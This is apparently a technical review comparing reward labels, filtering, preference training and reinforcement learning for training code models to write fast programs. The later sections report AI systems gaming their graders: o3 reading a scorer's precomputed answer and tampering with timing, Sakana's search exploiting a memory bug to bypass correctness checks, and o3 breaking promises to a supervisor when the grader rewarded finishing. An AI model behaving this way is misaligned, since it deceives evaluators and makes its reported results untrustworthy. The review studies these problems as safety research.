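If one program in a group of five succeeds and the others fail, the successful program gets an advantage of 2 and each failed one gets −0.5. Training makes the successful program more likely and the others less likely. If all five earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

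| Method | Effect on a slow program | What the trainer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered fine-tuning | None, it is discarded | Enough good programs |
| Reward-conditioned fine-tuning | More likely after a low label | Scored programs of mixed quality |
| Preference training | Less likely relative to a faster one | Pairs of programs for the same task |
| Reinforcement learning | Less likely if it scores below average | A way to score new programs during training |

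### Training time and results

Nichols, Polasam and colleagues (2024), in *Performance-Aligned LLMs for Generating Fast Code*, compared filtering, preference training and reinforcement learning, but not reward labels. They began with DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B and a large archive of contest programs whose running times they had measured. For filtering, they fine-tuned the model on one of the five fastest solutions to each problem. They then trained the resulting model further, with either preference pairs or reinforcement learning.

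The preference loss is DPO with a margin that depends on how much faster one program is than the other. When the faster program is at least three times as fast, the loss stays above 0.69 until training has raised its probability relative to the slower one's by a factor of about 150. In reinforcement learning, the reward is −1 for an incorrect contest program, 0 for a correct one that runs at the median human speed, and 1 for a correct one that runs twice that fast.

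The later journal version, *Performance-Aligned LLMs for Generating Fast HPC Code*, gives the training times on four A100 GPUs. The speedups below are relative to the median human submission on 100 held-out contest problems.

| Training | Time | Speedup | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 5.1 | 59.0% |
| Filtered fine-tuning | 12 hours | 12.3 | 72.4% |
| Filtered, then preference training | 12 + 18 hours | 17.0 | 64.8% |
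| Filtered, then reinforcement learning | 12 + 40 hours | 18.5 | 74.0% |

Preference training achieved about three quarters of the extra speedup from reinforcement learning in less than half the additional time. Unlike reinforcement learning, it also made the model write incorrect programs more often. Only 5% of the slow programs in its training pairs were incorrect, so most pairs taught the model only about speed. As second stages of training, both methods used data that the filtered model had not seen, which may explain part of their gains.

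Each step of reward-conditioned fine-tuning should take about as much compute as a step of filtered fine-tuning, because the loss is the same. A full pass takes more because there is more data. With ten equal bands, a trainer who keeps every band processes ten times as many programs as one who keeps only the top band. Preference training also has to compute probabilities under the original model. Reinforcement learning requires additional compute to generate and run new programs, and Nichols and colleagues spent 6 of the 40 hours training a model that scores programs without tests.

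The methods also fail in different ways. Reward-conditioned fine-tuning is as stable as ordinary supervised training, but the model may ignore the reward label. Reinforcement learning can make a model worse than it was before training, and in some of the experiments below it reduces correctness.

### Early comparisons with filtering and value learning

The first careful comparisons came from robotics and games. *RvS* (Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2021) found that a plain network with two hidden layers, trained to predict actions from a situation and a desired outcome, could match much more complicated methods that estimated values or used transformers. Performance depended heavily on the network's size and regularisation, and on whether the labels were rewards or goals. The approach was comparatively weak when the data came from random behaviour.

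*When should we prefer Decision Transformers for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Bhargava, Chitnis and colleagues, 2023) compared Decision Transformer with plain imitation and CQL, which estimates values. Decision Transformer needed more data than CQL but was more robust, and it did much better than both when rewards were rare and the data was poor. Decision Transformer and imitation were preferable to CQL for long tasks and for data from human demonstrators. CQL did best when the data was poor and there was a lot of randomness.

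An archive of contest programs resembles the cases where labels worked better. The programs were written by people, vary widely in quality, and receive a reward only once they are finished. Chance has little effect on the reward if the timings are reliable.

*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) compared five ways of using scores for toxicity, leaks of personal information and badly formatted Python code during pretraining. One was filtering, and another directly lowered the probability of bad text. A third, conditional training, labeled each sentence or line of code by putting one of two tokens before it, depending on its score.

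Conditional training gave the best overall trade-off between avoiding undesirable text and keeping the model's abilities. It reduced undesirable text by up to a factor of ten and did about as well as ordinary pretraining on other tasks. Filtering has a particular disadvantage in pretraining, because a discarded document may contain facts the model would not learn elsewhere. The models were about the size of the smallest GPT-2, so the results are limited evidence of how much the choice of method matters in a much larger model that receives extensive training after pretraining.

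### Later tests on code

*ACECode* is the closest test of labels against reinforcement learning for code speed. In that study, reinforcement learning beat PIE-style tags on both speed and correctness for all four models. *Towards Better Correctness and Efficiency in Code Generation* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared a wider range of methods on one model, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, but did not test labels.

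The model wrote many solutions to each training problem. Filtered fine-tuning used the fastest correct one. DPO used pairs of correct and incorrect programs, and pairs of fast and slow ones. The comparison also included GRPO and RLOO, a similar algorithm that compares each program's reward with the average reward of the others in its group. EvalPerf and Mercury are sets of programming problems, and a higher speed score is better on both.

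| Training | EvalPerf speed | Mercury speed | EvalPerf correct | Mercury correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.60 | 74.80 | 77.50% | 77.20% |
| Filtered fine-tuning | 77.85 | 66.36 | 79.19% | 83.20% |
| DPO | 87.61 | 72.23 | 81.89% | 85.47% |
| GRPO | 83.96 | 79.15 | 81.39% | 87.50% |
| RLOO | 81.97 | 76.00 | 82.46% | 89.92% |

On Mercury, whose problems are harder, filtered fine-tuning made the model's programs slower, even though the model was trained only on its fastest correct solutions. Feng and colleagues suggest that when the original model solves a hard problem, it usually does so by brute force. Even its fastest correct program would then be slow, and training would teach the model to write more programs like it. Labels based on rank within each problem have the same weakness.

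The results also depended on the mix of preference pairs. The model solved 87.20% of EvalPerf problems when trained only on correctness pairs, but 74.70% when trained only on speed pairs, which was fewer than before training. Its programs were hardly any faster with speed pairs alone than with correctness pairs alone. Correctness also fell with PIE's speed-only tags.

GRPO improved program speed sooner than RLOO, but the correctness of its programs declined later in training. This may be because GRPO divides advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards. If four programs have rewards of 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 and 1.01, the last gets an advantage of 1.73, the same as if the rewards were 0, 0, 0 and 1. A tiny difference in speed, or an error in measuring it, can then count as much as the difference between a working program and a broken one. Feng and colleagues got their best balance of speed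 and correctness by training with DPO on mostly correctness pairs, then with RLOO on rewards for speed. This reached 88.82 and 84.32% on EvalPerf, and 79.04 and 90.78% on Mercury.

### Reward tokens before reinforcement learning

GRPO relies on differences in reward within a group of attempts, which is a problem for models that have already learned from expert examples. If a model succeeds on a task 95% of the time, all five attempts in a group will earn the same reward about 77% of the time, and the model will learn nothing from those groups.

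Zhong, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *RC-GRPO*, use reward tokens to make the attempts differ. Their tasks come from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, where a model carries out several requests in a row using tools such as a simulated file system. An attempt earns 1 if it makes every essential call and leaves the system in the right state, and 0 otherwise. Training has two stages:

1. **Reward-conditioned fine-tuning.** The model trains on expert attempts with a high-reward token in the prompt and on failed attempts with a low-reward token.
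2. **RC-GRPO.** The model makes five attempts at each task. Each attempt gets one of the two tokens at random, and GRPO then compares the rewards as usual.

At test time the model always gets the high-reward token. If it succeeds 95% of the time with that token and 5% of the time with the other, all five attempts will earn the same reward only about 6% of the time. Zhong and colleagues prove that the expected variance of the rewards in a group is at least

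((G − 1)/G) × p(1 − p) × ε²

where G is the group size, p is the chance of choosing the high-reward token, and ε is the difference in success rates between the tokens. In this example the bound is 0.16, whereas a model that always succeeded 95% of the time would have an expected variance of 0.04.

They tested each stage with and without tokens on two models:

| First stage | Second stage | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
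|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 11.25% | 0.00% |
| Expert attempts only | GRPO | 48.75% | 35.00% |
| Expert attempts only | RC-GRPO | 46.25% | 35.00% |
| Labelled successes and failures | GRPO | 73.75% | 46.25% |
| Labelled successes and failures | RC-GRPO | 85.00% | 48.75% |

The tokens did not help a model trained only on expert attempts, because its training data did not contain them. They helped only after the model had learned what they meant in the first stage.

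Using tokens in the second stage raised Qwen's score from 59 to 68 of the 80 test tasks (11.25 percentage points) and Llama's from 37 to 39 (2.5 points). A score near 80% on this test has a standard error of about 4.5 points, so Llama's gain could easily be chance and Qwen's is not conclusive.

Changing the first stage made a larger difference, raising Qwen from 39 tasks to 59 under ordinary GRPO. But the two versions of this stage differed in more than their labels. The expert-only version used 720 attempts for two passes, while the labelled version used 1,440, half of them failures, for five. The labelled version therefore processed five times as many examples and repeated each expert attempt more often. The listed batch sizes for reinforcement learning also differed, at 64 for the GRPO baseline and 256 for RC-GRPO.

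A fairer test would train on the same 1,440 attempts for the same number of passes, but without the tokens. In the maths experiments of Wang and colleagues, most of the benefit of training on failed attempts remained when those attempts were unlabelled. Zhong and colleagues also don't report a score for reward-conditioned fine-tuning alone, so it is unclear how much reinforcement learning added.

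Their evidence about why the method works is weaker than the scores showing that it does. Late in training, the spread between the highest and lowest advantage was 3.58 for the full method and 3.46 for ordinary GRPO after the same first stage. The expert-only model with RC-GRPO had a similar spread, 3.51, but scored far lower than either. Five rewards of 0 or 1 can't produce a spread above 2.5, so the logged figures presumably cover more than one group at a time.

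The second stage may also weaken the effect of the reward tokens. The reward depends only on whether the attempt succeeds, so GRPO trains the model to succeed even after the low-reward token. A penalty for moving away from the first-stage model slows this down. The tokens also help little on tasks the model almost always fails, because using the low-reward token only adds more failures to the group.

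### Rewarding speed without losing correctness

Reinforcement learning for writing fast code has the same problem of identical rewards, and running times are also noisy. In one run where the reward required a program to be both correct and fast, Chambon and colleagues found that around 40 to 50% of groups gave no useful comparison at the start. Reward tokens might help here, but Zhong and colleagues tested them only on tool use.

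Chambon and colleagues compared several rewards on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that writes programs to solve contest problems. The table gives the share of first attempts that were correct, and the share that were both correct and fast enough to rank in the fastest half or the fastest 30% of human solutions.

| Reward | Correct | Fastest half | Fastest 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness, original tests | 43.5% | 18.0% | 7.7% |
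| Correctness, improved tests | 46.9% | 20.6% | 9.3% |
| Correctness and running time, improved tests | 43.1% | 21.7% | 10.9% |
| Correctness and rank against people, improved tests | about 47% | 31.3% | 19.1% |

Adding the running time directly to the reward made programs only slightly faster and somewhat less likely to be correct. The best setup checked whether each program ranked in the top 30% against human solutions to the same problem. PIE used a similar ranking within each problem to tag archived programs, while Chambon and colleagues used theirs to reward new ones.

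They also had to change GRPO by no longer dividing by the standard deviation, using larger batches and discarding attempts more than 30 training steps old. Larger batches alone raised the share of programs in the fastest 30% by up to 60% in relative terms. One run used 64 H100 GPUs for about a day, or roughly 1,500 GPU hours. Nichols and colleagues used about 48 GPU hours for filtered fine-tuning on older hardware, although the two projects differed in many other ways.

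Jing, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *RLPF*, give partial credit to programs that don't work yet. The name stands for reinforcement learning from performance feedback. Nichols and colleagues had already used the abbreviation in 2024 for their own method, which combined PPO with a learned model for scoring programs. The 2026 method uses GRPO and scores programs by running them:

| Result | Reward |
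|---|---|
| No program found in the answer | −0.05 |
| Doesn't compile | 0 |
| Compiles but crashes | 0.05 |
| Runs but gives a wrong answer | 0.10 |
| Correct | At least 0.15, and more if faster |

The reward for a correct program depends mainly on how far it reduces the running time from that of a simple baseline program towards that of an expert's program. If the baseline takes 8 seconds and the expert's program takes 2, a program that takes 5 seconds closes half the gap and earns 0.5. It also gets a bonus of 0.16 for beating the baseline. Matching the expert would earn another 0.10.

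Jing and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on 1,413 tasks and tested it on 306 others. The last column shows the average share of the gap closed, counting incorrect programs as zero.

| Reward | Correct | Faster than baseline | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 11.1% | 8.2% | 8.1% |
| Correctness only | 50.0% | 31.7% | 29.0% |
| Running time only | 37.9% | 31.7% | 24.7% |
| Full reward | 54.6% | 46.4% | 38.6% |

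More than a third of the correctness-only model's correct programs were no faster than the baseline, compared with 15% for the model trained on the full reward. The advantage mostly disappeared on another benchmark, where the trained model's programs were only 3.9% faster than the original model's on problems both solved.

The researchers trained each version only once, so the differences between versions may be unreliable. Correctness fell from 54.6% to 39.9% when they removed the 0.10 bonus for matching the expert. That is a surprisingly large drop for such a small change to the reward, and chance differences between training runs may account for much of it.

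### PerfCoder and MaxCode

Yang, Lu and colleagues use reinforcement learning to train a small model, PerfCoder, to suggest how to speed up a program. A larger model with fixed parameters then writes the code. The reward is −100 if the code doesn't compile, −1 if it is slower than the original, and the square of the speedup otherwise. GRPO compares four sets of suggestions for the same program. When a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote the code, training the 1.5-billion-parameter PerfCoder raised the speedup from 2.54 to 3.03, but correctness fell from 62.27% to 59.00%.

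PerfCoder also allows a rare comparison of a newer supervised method with PIE's tags on the same model and test programs. With tags, CodeLlama 7B's first attempts had a speedup of 2.45 and were correct 34.76% of the time. When the model was trained on PerfCoder's strategies instead, its first attempts had a speedup of 1.94 and were correct 31.60% of the time.

The comparison is only approximate because PerfCoder used 5,000 pairs instead of about 78,000 and checked each program with 20 tests, while PIE's test problems had a median of 104. Even so, the comparison doesn't suggest that written strategies are better supervision than tags for the older model.

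*MaxCode* works without training the model that writes the code. It prompts Claude 3.7 Sonnet for eight new versions of a program, runs them, and keeps the best for the next round, for up to eight rounds. The prompt includes the best result so far and a critique of what might be slow. Like a reward label, this puts a reward in the prompt, but the reward is a score the search has already reached rather than a target for the next program.

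On 68 PIE problems, the median speedup of the best program was 1.74. The same search without the critique and best result reached 1.42, and 64 independent attempts reached 1.32. These medians can't be compared with the average speedups from PIE or PerfCoder, because a few very large speedups can raise an average without changing the median. Adding both the critique and the full history of attempts to the prompt worked best on PIE. Adding only one kind of information helped less and sometimes made results slightly worse.

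The researchers also trained a 7-billion-parameter model to predict which of five reward bands a line of search would eventually reach, so that the software could run only the promising programs. On PIE, the predictions improved the search's average rank but lowered its median speedup from 1.72 to 1.62. On one set of GPU programs, they lowered the median speedup from 3.24 to 2.44.

### When reward labels still make sense

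Labels suit a trainer who has a large archive of scored outputs but can't easily score new ones. The scores might come from laboratory experiments, or be timings from a machine that no longer exists. Reinforcement learning would then need a model to predict the scores, and the policy could learn to exploit that model's mistakes. Labels are most likely to help if the archive has several outputs of different quality for each task and the scores depend little on luck.

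Reward labels are also useful when people want more than one kind of output from the same model. For example, a user might accept a slightly slower program that is easier to read. Filtering, preference training and reinforcement learning usually build one preference into the model, while reward labels can let the user choose when generating the output.

If the archive contains many excellent outputs, filtering is the better starting point. It takes less compute and doesn't depend on the model learning what the reward labels mean, and it did about as well as conditioning on those labels in Decision Transformer's simulated robot tasks.

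For ordinary code optimisation, a trainer can usually run new programs, which favours reinforcement learning or search. Reward labels are a particularly poor choice if a model already writes better programs than those in the archive, because training on the archive could make the model worse. Labels are also risky when users need the first attempt to work, unless they record correctness as well as speed.

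A team that can run programs but can't afford a large reinforcement learning system could use a relabelling loop, because generating programs, timing them and training the model don't have to happen at the same time.

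## What if the reward is wrong, and does the model come to pursue it?

Conditioning on a top label selects for outputs that the scorer rates highly, including those it rates highly by mistake. If large scoring errors are rare enough, a stricter label still produces better outputs. Otherwise, the highest scores come mostly from errors, and a stricter label can make the outputs worse. A reward-conditioned model can therefore write programs that cheat a timer even if the model isn't pursuing a high score.

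Experiments on whether models pursue reward have focused on reinforcement learning. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found that reward-seeking increased while OpenAI trained o3. There seems to be no published test of this kind on a reward-conditioned model.

### Asking for a high score when scores contain errors

People want programs that are fast and correct, but a trainer can only label what a timer and a set of tests report. A measured reward that stands in for the outcome people want is called a proxy reward. It can be written as

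U = V + X

where V is the true quality of an output and X is the error in its score. If a label means "score above t", a perfectly trained model given that label produces outputs with an average true quality of E[V | U > t].

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this average rises without limit as t rises, provided that errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and that quality has no upper limit. Light-tailed means that P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t) approaches 0 as t rises, as it does for a bell curve.

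If the errors have a heavy tail and quality has a sufficiently lighter one, average quality eventually falls back to E[V], the average with no label. This is called "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

The table shows both cases. True quality and both kinds of error have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. True quality follows a bell curve. The heavy-tailed errors follow a rescaled t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, which produces extreme values much more often than a bell curve does.

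| Score above | Average quality, bell-curve errors | Average quality, heavy-tailed errors | Share of outputs above, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 50% |
| 2 | 1.32 | 1.37 | 6.3% |
| 4 | 2.21 | 0.98 | 0.49% |
| 6 | 3.15 | 0.56 | 0.11% |
| 10 | 5.10 | 0.31 | 0.02% |

*When is Goodhart catastrophic* (Thomas and Kwa, 2023) explains the difference. When errors follow a bell curve, each further increase in error is much rarer than the last, so a very high score most likely comes from an output with fairly high quality and a fairly large error. When errors are heavy-tailed, it most likely comes from an output of ordinary quality with an enormous error.

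Moderate selection helps in both cases. With ten equal bands, the top label marks the best 10% of scores, well within the safe range in this example. Problems begin when the label marks only about one output in 200.

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which also underlies Russo's theorem, gives a more general limit. If a fraction q of the data has a given label, conditioning on that label can raise the average error by at most √(1/q − 1) standard deviations. The limit is 3 standard deviations for the top tenth of the data and about 32 for the top thousandth.

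A limit on KL divergence gives no such protection. Kwa and colleagues proved that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, a policy can reach any average proxy reward while staying as close as you like to the original model in KL divergence. It only has to produce, on rare occasions, outputs that the proxy enormously overrates.

### Are the errors really independent?

Independence is the most questionable assumption in these results. One reviewer of Thomas and Kwa's post objected that a proxy often works in ordinary situations and fails in unusual ones. For example, smiles are a good sign of happiness until a system starts making smiling dolls.

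Kwa and colleagues give a case where light-tailed errors don't help. Quality follows a bell curve. Ordinary outputs, those within one standard deviation of the mean, have bell-curve errors, and all other outputs are scored accurately. Very high scores then come almost entirely from ordinary outputs with large errors. Making the best outputs' scores more accurate has therefore removed the benefit of strict selection, and average quality stops growing as the threshold rises. The paper gives the limit of this average as 0, but it is 1, because better ordinary outputs need slightly smaller errors to reach the threshold.

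To see how real scores are distributed, they also had Llama 7B-chat write 16,000 short texts and scored them with Starling 7B-alpha, a model trained to rate chatbot responses. The scores were roughly bell-shaped, which suggests light-tailed errors.

Program speedups are more prone to extreme errors because they are ratios. If a bug makes the timer record 0.0001 seconds for a program that takes 1 second, the reported speedup is 10,000 times too high. Ranking programs into bands prevents one such number from dominating an average, but the program still gets the label 10/10.

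### Programs that fool the timer

In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced a system for writing GPU programs. The system used existing language models in an evolutionary search, which keeps the fastest programs and varies them. Sakana reported that the programs ran common machine-learning operations 10 to 100 times as fast as standard versions. Outside users tested the programs and found that some of the gains weren't real. The company then acknowledged that its system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code, which let some programs avoid the correctness check.

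In June 2025, METR, an organisation that tests AI models, described another case. It had asked o3, which OpenAI had trained with reinforcement learning, to write a fast GPU program. o3's program searched the running scorer for the correct answer, which the scorer had already computed, and returned it. The program also interfered with the timing.

Neither system used reward labels, but training with labels would pass such tricks on to a model if the training data contained them. Suppose one program in 1,000 exploits the timer, and these programs always get the top label. If the top label covers a tenth of the archive, 1% of the programs under it are exploits. That share rises if the label is rarer, as it does for lucky attempts. Without reward labels, PIE's models produced programs that gained speed by reserving too little memory, and a timer would have scored those programs highly too.

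A relabelling loop can make this much worse. If the trainer ranks only the newest programs in each round, and the exploits always have the shortest times, their share grows tenfold each round, from 0.1% to 1%, 10% and finally 100%. Inspecting the top band by hand after every round would be an easy safeguard, since the exploits collect there.

### Tying bad behaviour to a label nobody uses

Giving low reward labels to programs that cheat might also make a model safer. If every such program in the training data follows the label 1/10, the model may learn to cheat only after that label, which users never request.

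Experiments on inoculation prompting test a similar idea. Researchers add an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the unwanted behaviour in the training examples, then remove the instruction at test time. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan et al., 2025) illustrates this with training answers that were always in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model learned to write in capitals but still answered in English at test time.

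A more serious test used code with security flaws. Ordinary training on such code can make a model malicious in unrelated conversations, which is called emergent misalignment. When the researchers added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts, the resulting model did not show this effect, either without a system prompt or with one asking it to be helpful, honest and harmless.

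The behaviour was still easy to bring back with the prompt "You are evil", and to some degree with "You write insecure code" or even "You write secure code". Similar triggers would be hard to avoid in a reward-conditioned model, because users who want good code often mention security.

A second 2025 paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* by Wichers and colleagues, applied the method to code that cheats on tests. The training prompts asked for programs that work only on the given test cases and fail on other inputs. The models learned less of the cheating but kept most of the intended skill. Instructions that drew out more of the unwanted behaviour before training did more to keep the models from learning it.

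In a smaller experiment with 3,372 instructions, half for training and half for testing, Wichers and colleagues trained a model to give playful, brief answers. When the training prompts asked for brevity, the model became almost as playful as it did with neutral prompts, but hardly any briefer. The method can also leave a model showing less of a trait than before training, as happened in one case where the prompt drew out more of the trait than the training called for.

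Inoculation has also helped in reinforcement learning. Anthropic researchers reported in November 2025 that telling a model during training that cheating was acceptable reduced its wider misbehaviour by 75 to 90%, even though it cheated in nearly every attempt. Højmark and colleagues call inoculation a partial remedy, citing later work in which it still led to unwanted generalisation.

These results support tying bad behaviour to a prompt, but they may not carry over to a label such as 1/10. An instruction to cheat makes a model more likely to cheat even before this training, so the training has less to change, whereas a new reward token has no such effect at first. A label in words, such as "this program cheats the timer", might work better, but nobody seems to have compared the two.

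Trainers can also weaken the separation by dropping the labels from some examples. The model then learns to produce the whole mixture, including the cheating, when it sees no label.

The biggest limitation is that a low label can isolate bad behaviour only if the scorer detects it. Code that exploits the timer to score 10/10 gets the top label, so training associates the exploit with the label that users request.

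In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) tried to confine reward hacking to part of the model instead of a prompt. When a monitor detects cheating during reinforcement learning, their method restricts the resulting update to a separate set of parameters, which they delete after training. In experiments with small models and simple monitors, the deletion could also prevent cheating that the monitors missed. Users can request bad behaviour from a reward-conditioned model by prompting it with a low label, but they cannot request behaviour that was stored in the deleted parameters.

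### Can reward shape a model without becoming its goal?

Højmark and colleagues call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on beliefs about what the grader rewards. High rewards alone don't make a model reward-seeking, since a model that writes hash tables out of habit may score very well without representing a grader at all.

Alex Turner argued in a 2022 essay, *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*, that reward in reinforcement learning strengthens whatever computations led to it. If a robot earns reward for putting away rubbish, training strengthens the habits and aims that got the rubbish put away. It doesn't follow that the robot will want reward, just as a person whose brain releases dopamine doesn't necessarily want dopamine.

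One reply is that enough training may favour an agent with a single fixed goal. *In Defense of Wrapper-Minds* points out that each correction tends to make the next one smaller. A collection of habits will keep failing in new situations where an agent that aims directly at what is rewarded in training may succeed.

*Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to study when a language model comes to pursue reward. Reasoning about how to get reward works in more training environments than a habit does. The more varied the environments, the more likely such reasoning is to dominate, even if it was very rare at the start.

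*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* shows that training can also strengthen a goal close to reward. Suppose a model's goal is a high number in the log file that records its rewards. Editing the file without changing the reward used in training does not strengthen that goal. But if the model's best option is to pass the tests, doing so raises both the logged number and the reward used in training, so training strengthens the goal along with the behaviour.

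These replies are weaker for reward-conditioned fine-tuning, because a higher score doesn't lower the loss. Suppose a model always tried to write the fastest program, whatever the label. If the labels divided the training examples into ten equal bands, the model would predict the wrong kind of program for nine tenths of them, and training would correct it. A model that writes the kind of program the label describes wouldn't need this correction, and it would behave like the first model only when a user asks for 10/10.

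But reward conditioning also makes reward more visible to the model. Turner's argument concerns a signal that acts on the model from outside. A reward label is part of the prompt, so the model has to represent something about the score to use it. It could then use that representation for other purposes, especially if reinforcement learning follows.

### Imitating an agent that wants a high score

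A model with no goal of its own might still imitate something that has one. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger et al., 2023) examines this risk. It treats language models as text predictors and considers what happens when people condition them on desired outcomes.

The main risk discussed in *Conditioning Predictive Models* is that a model asked for an exceptionally good text may predict what a powerful AI system would write. If such systems often have harmful aims, an accurate predictor would also reproduce the harmful parts of their writing. One way to reduce the risk is to ask for text that a capable person could plausibly have written.

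A similar problem arises with an extreme speedup. Suppose one program in a million really is 10,000 times as fast as the original, while one in 100,000 only appears to be because it exploits the timer. About 91% of the programs labelled "speedup: 10000" are then exploits. A model that has learned this proportion correctly will usually write an exploit when asked for that speedup, even though it is not pursuing a high score.

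The concern applies most to models that have learned a lot about who writes what and why. In PIE, people wrote all the programs in the main training set, and the highest label, 10/10, meant only that a program was in the top tenth. That data gives a model little evidence that 10/10 indicates a powerful AI author. An archive with many programs by AI agents, some of which had learned to cheat, would give it more.

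### Changing what a model believes about its grader

When the grader rewards what people want, a model that pursues reward behaves the same way as one that does what people want. Højmark and colleagues separated the two by changing the models' beliefs. They generated thousands of artificial documents, such as news articles and company memos, about what different authorities prefer, then fine-tuned two copies of the same model. One copy learned, for example, that graders prefer list comprehensions (a compact way of building lists in Python) and users prefer ordinary loops, while the other learned the reverse.

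Both sets of documents had to describe a conflict because, in early tests with documents about only one authority, models often assumed that the other authorities agreed with it. A shift towards comprehensions could then mean that the model was trying to please users.

If R is how often the model uses the feature f, the measure of reward-seeking is

logit R(grader wants f, users don't) − logit R(users want f, grader doesn't)

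where the logit of a rate R is log(R/(1 − R)). A positive value means that the model sides with the grader. The documents describe only what the authorities prefer, not how AI models respond, so the model can't simply copy behaviour from them.

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks with comprehensions, the method correctly identified which authority each version had been trained to please.

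They then tested checkpoints of o3 from a reinforcement learning run without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the model's preference for the grader's side rose during training. Its preferences between other authorities changed comparatively little.

One evaluation made the model choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

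| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint's honesty depended heavily on what it expected the grader to reward. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents also lowered the rate well below its original level, perhaps because they drew attention to honesty in general.

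Training gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests also increased its reward-seeking. Its average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points.

vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to reproduce the effect of reinforcement learning on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after that stage. The effect did not appear. This was a small course project on a different model, so it doesn't overturn the o3 result, but it suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always produce reward-seeking.

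### Traits that spread without causing reward

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, gives a mathematical account of why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. The framework separates the training pressures that act on a trait and predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. This agrees with the simpler model in *Physics of RL*.

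But a trait can spread without contributing to reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) includes a simulation in which only an output's hidden quality affects its chance of reward. The simulation makes another trait more common among high-quality outputs, so the trait correlates with reward although neither causes the other.

Reward conditioning would spread such a trait too. If s is 1 for outputs with the trait and 0 for the others, Bayes' rule gives

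change in the trait's frequency = Cov(s, p(top | y)) / p(top)

Suppose half of the programs are good and earn the top label 80% of the time, while the rest earn it 20% of the time. If 60% of the good programs and 20% of the others have long comments, conditioning on the top label raises the share with long comments from 40% to 52%, even though the comments don't make any program faster. An increase in a trait under a high label therefore doesn't show that the model uses the trait to get a high score.

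### What a direct test would vary

Researchers could adapt the method of Højmark and colleagues to a reward-conditioned model by varying the label as well as the documents. They would train a model on labelled programs, then make two copies with opposite beliefs about whether the grader or users prefer comprehensions. They would ask each copy for programs with the labels 10/10 and 1/10, and see how its use of comprehensions changed.

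| What the model has learned | Effect of the documents at 10/10 | Effect at 1/10 |
|---|---|---|
| Each label goes with certain kinds of code | None | None |
| The label states how the grader will judge the code | Towards the grader's preference | Away from the grader's preference |
| A high score is always worth getting | Towards the grader's preference | Towards the grader's preference |

The low label matters most because the last two rows differ only there. A researcher who tests only 10/10, as PIE did, could mistake a model that follows its instructions for one that pursues reward.

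The test would also need a model trained on the same programs without labels, because the documents might change coding style on their own. Researchers could also give the labelled model some reinforcement learning and repeat the test. If the model then began to favour what the grader prefers even at 1/10, the reinforcement learning would be the likely cause.

Finding no change would be harder to interpret. The model might not be pursuing a high score, or it might not have connected "10/10" with the grader in the documents. Asking the model what the grader prefers and what 10/10 means would help distinguish these explanations.
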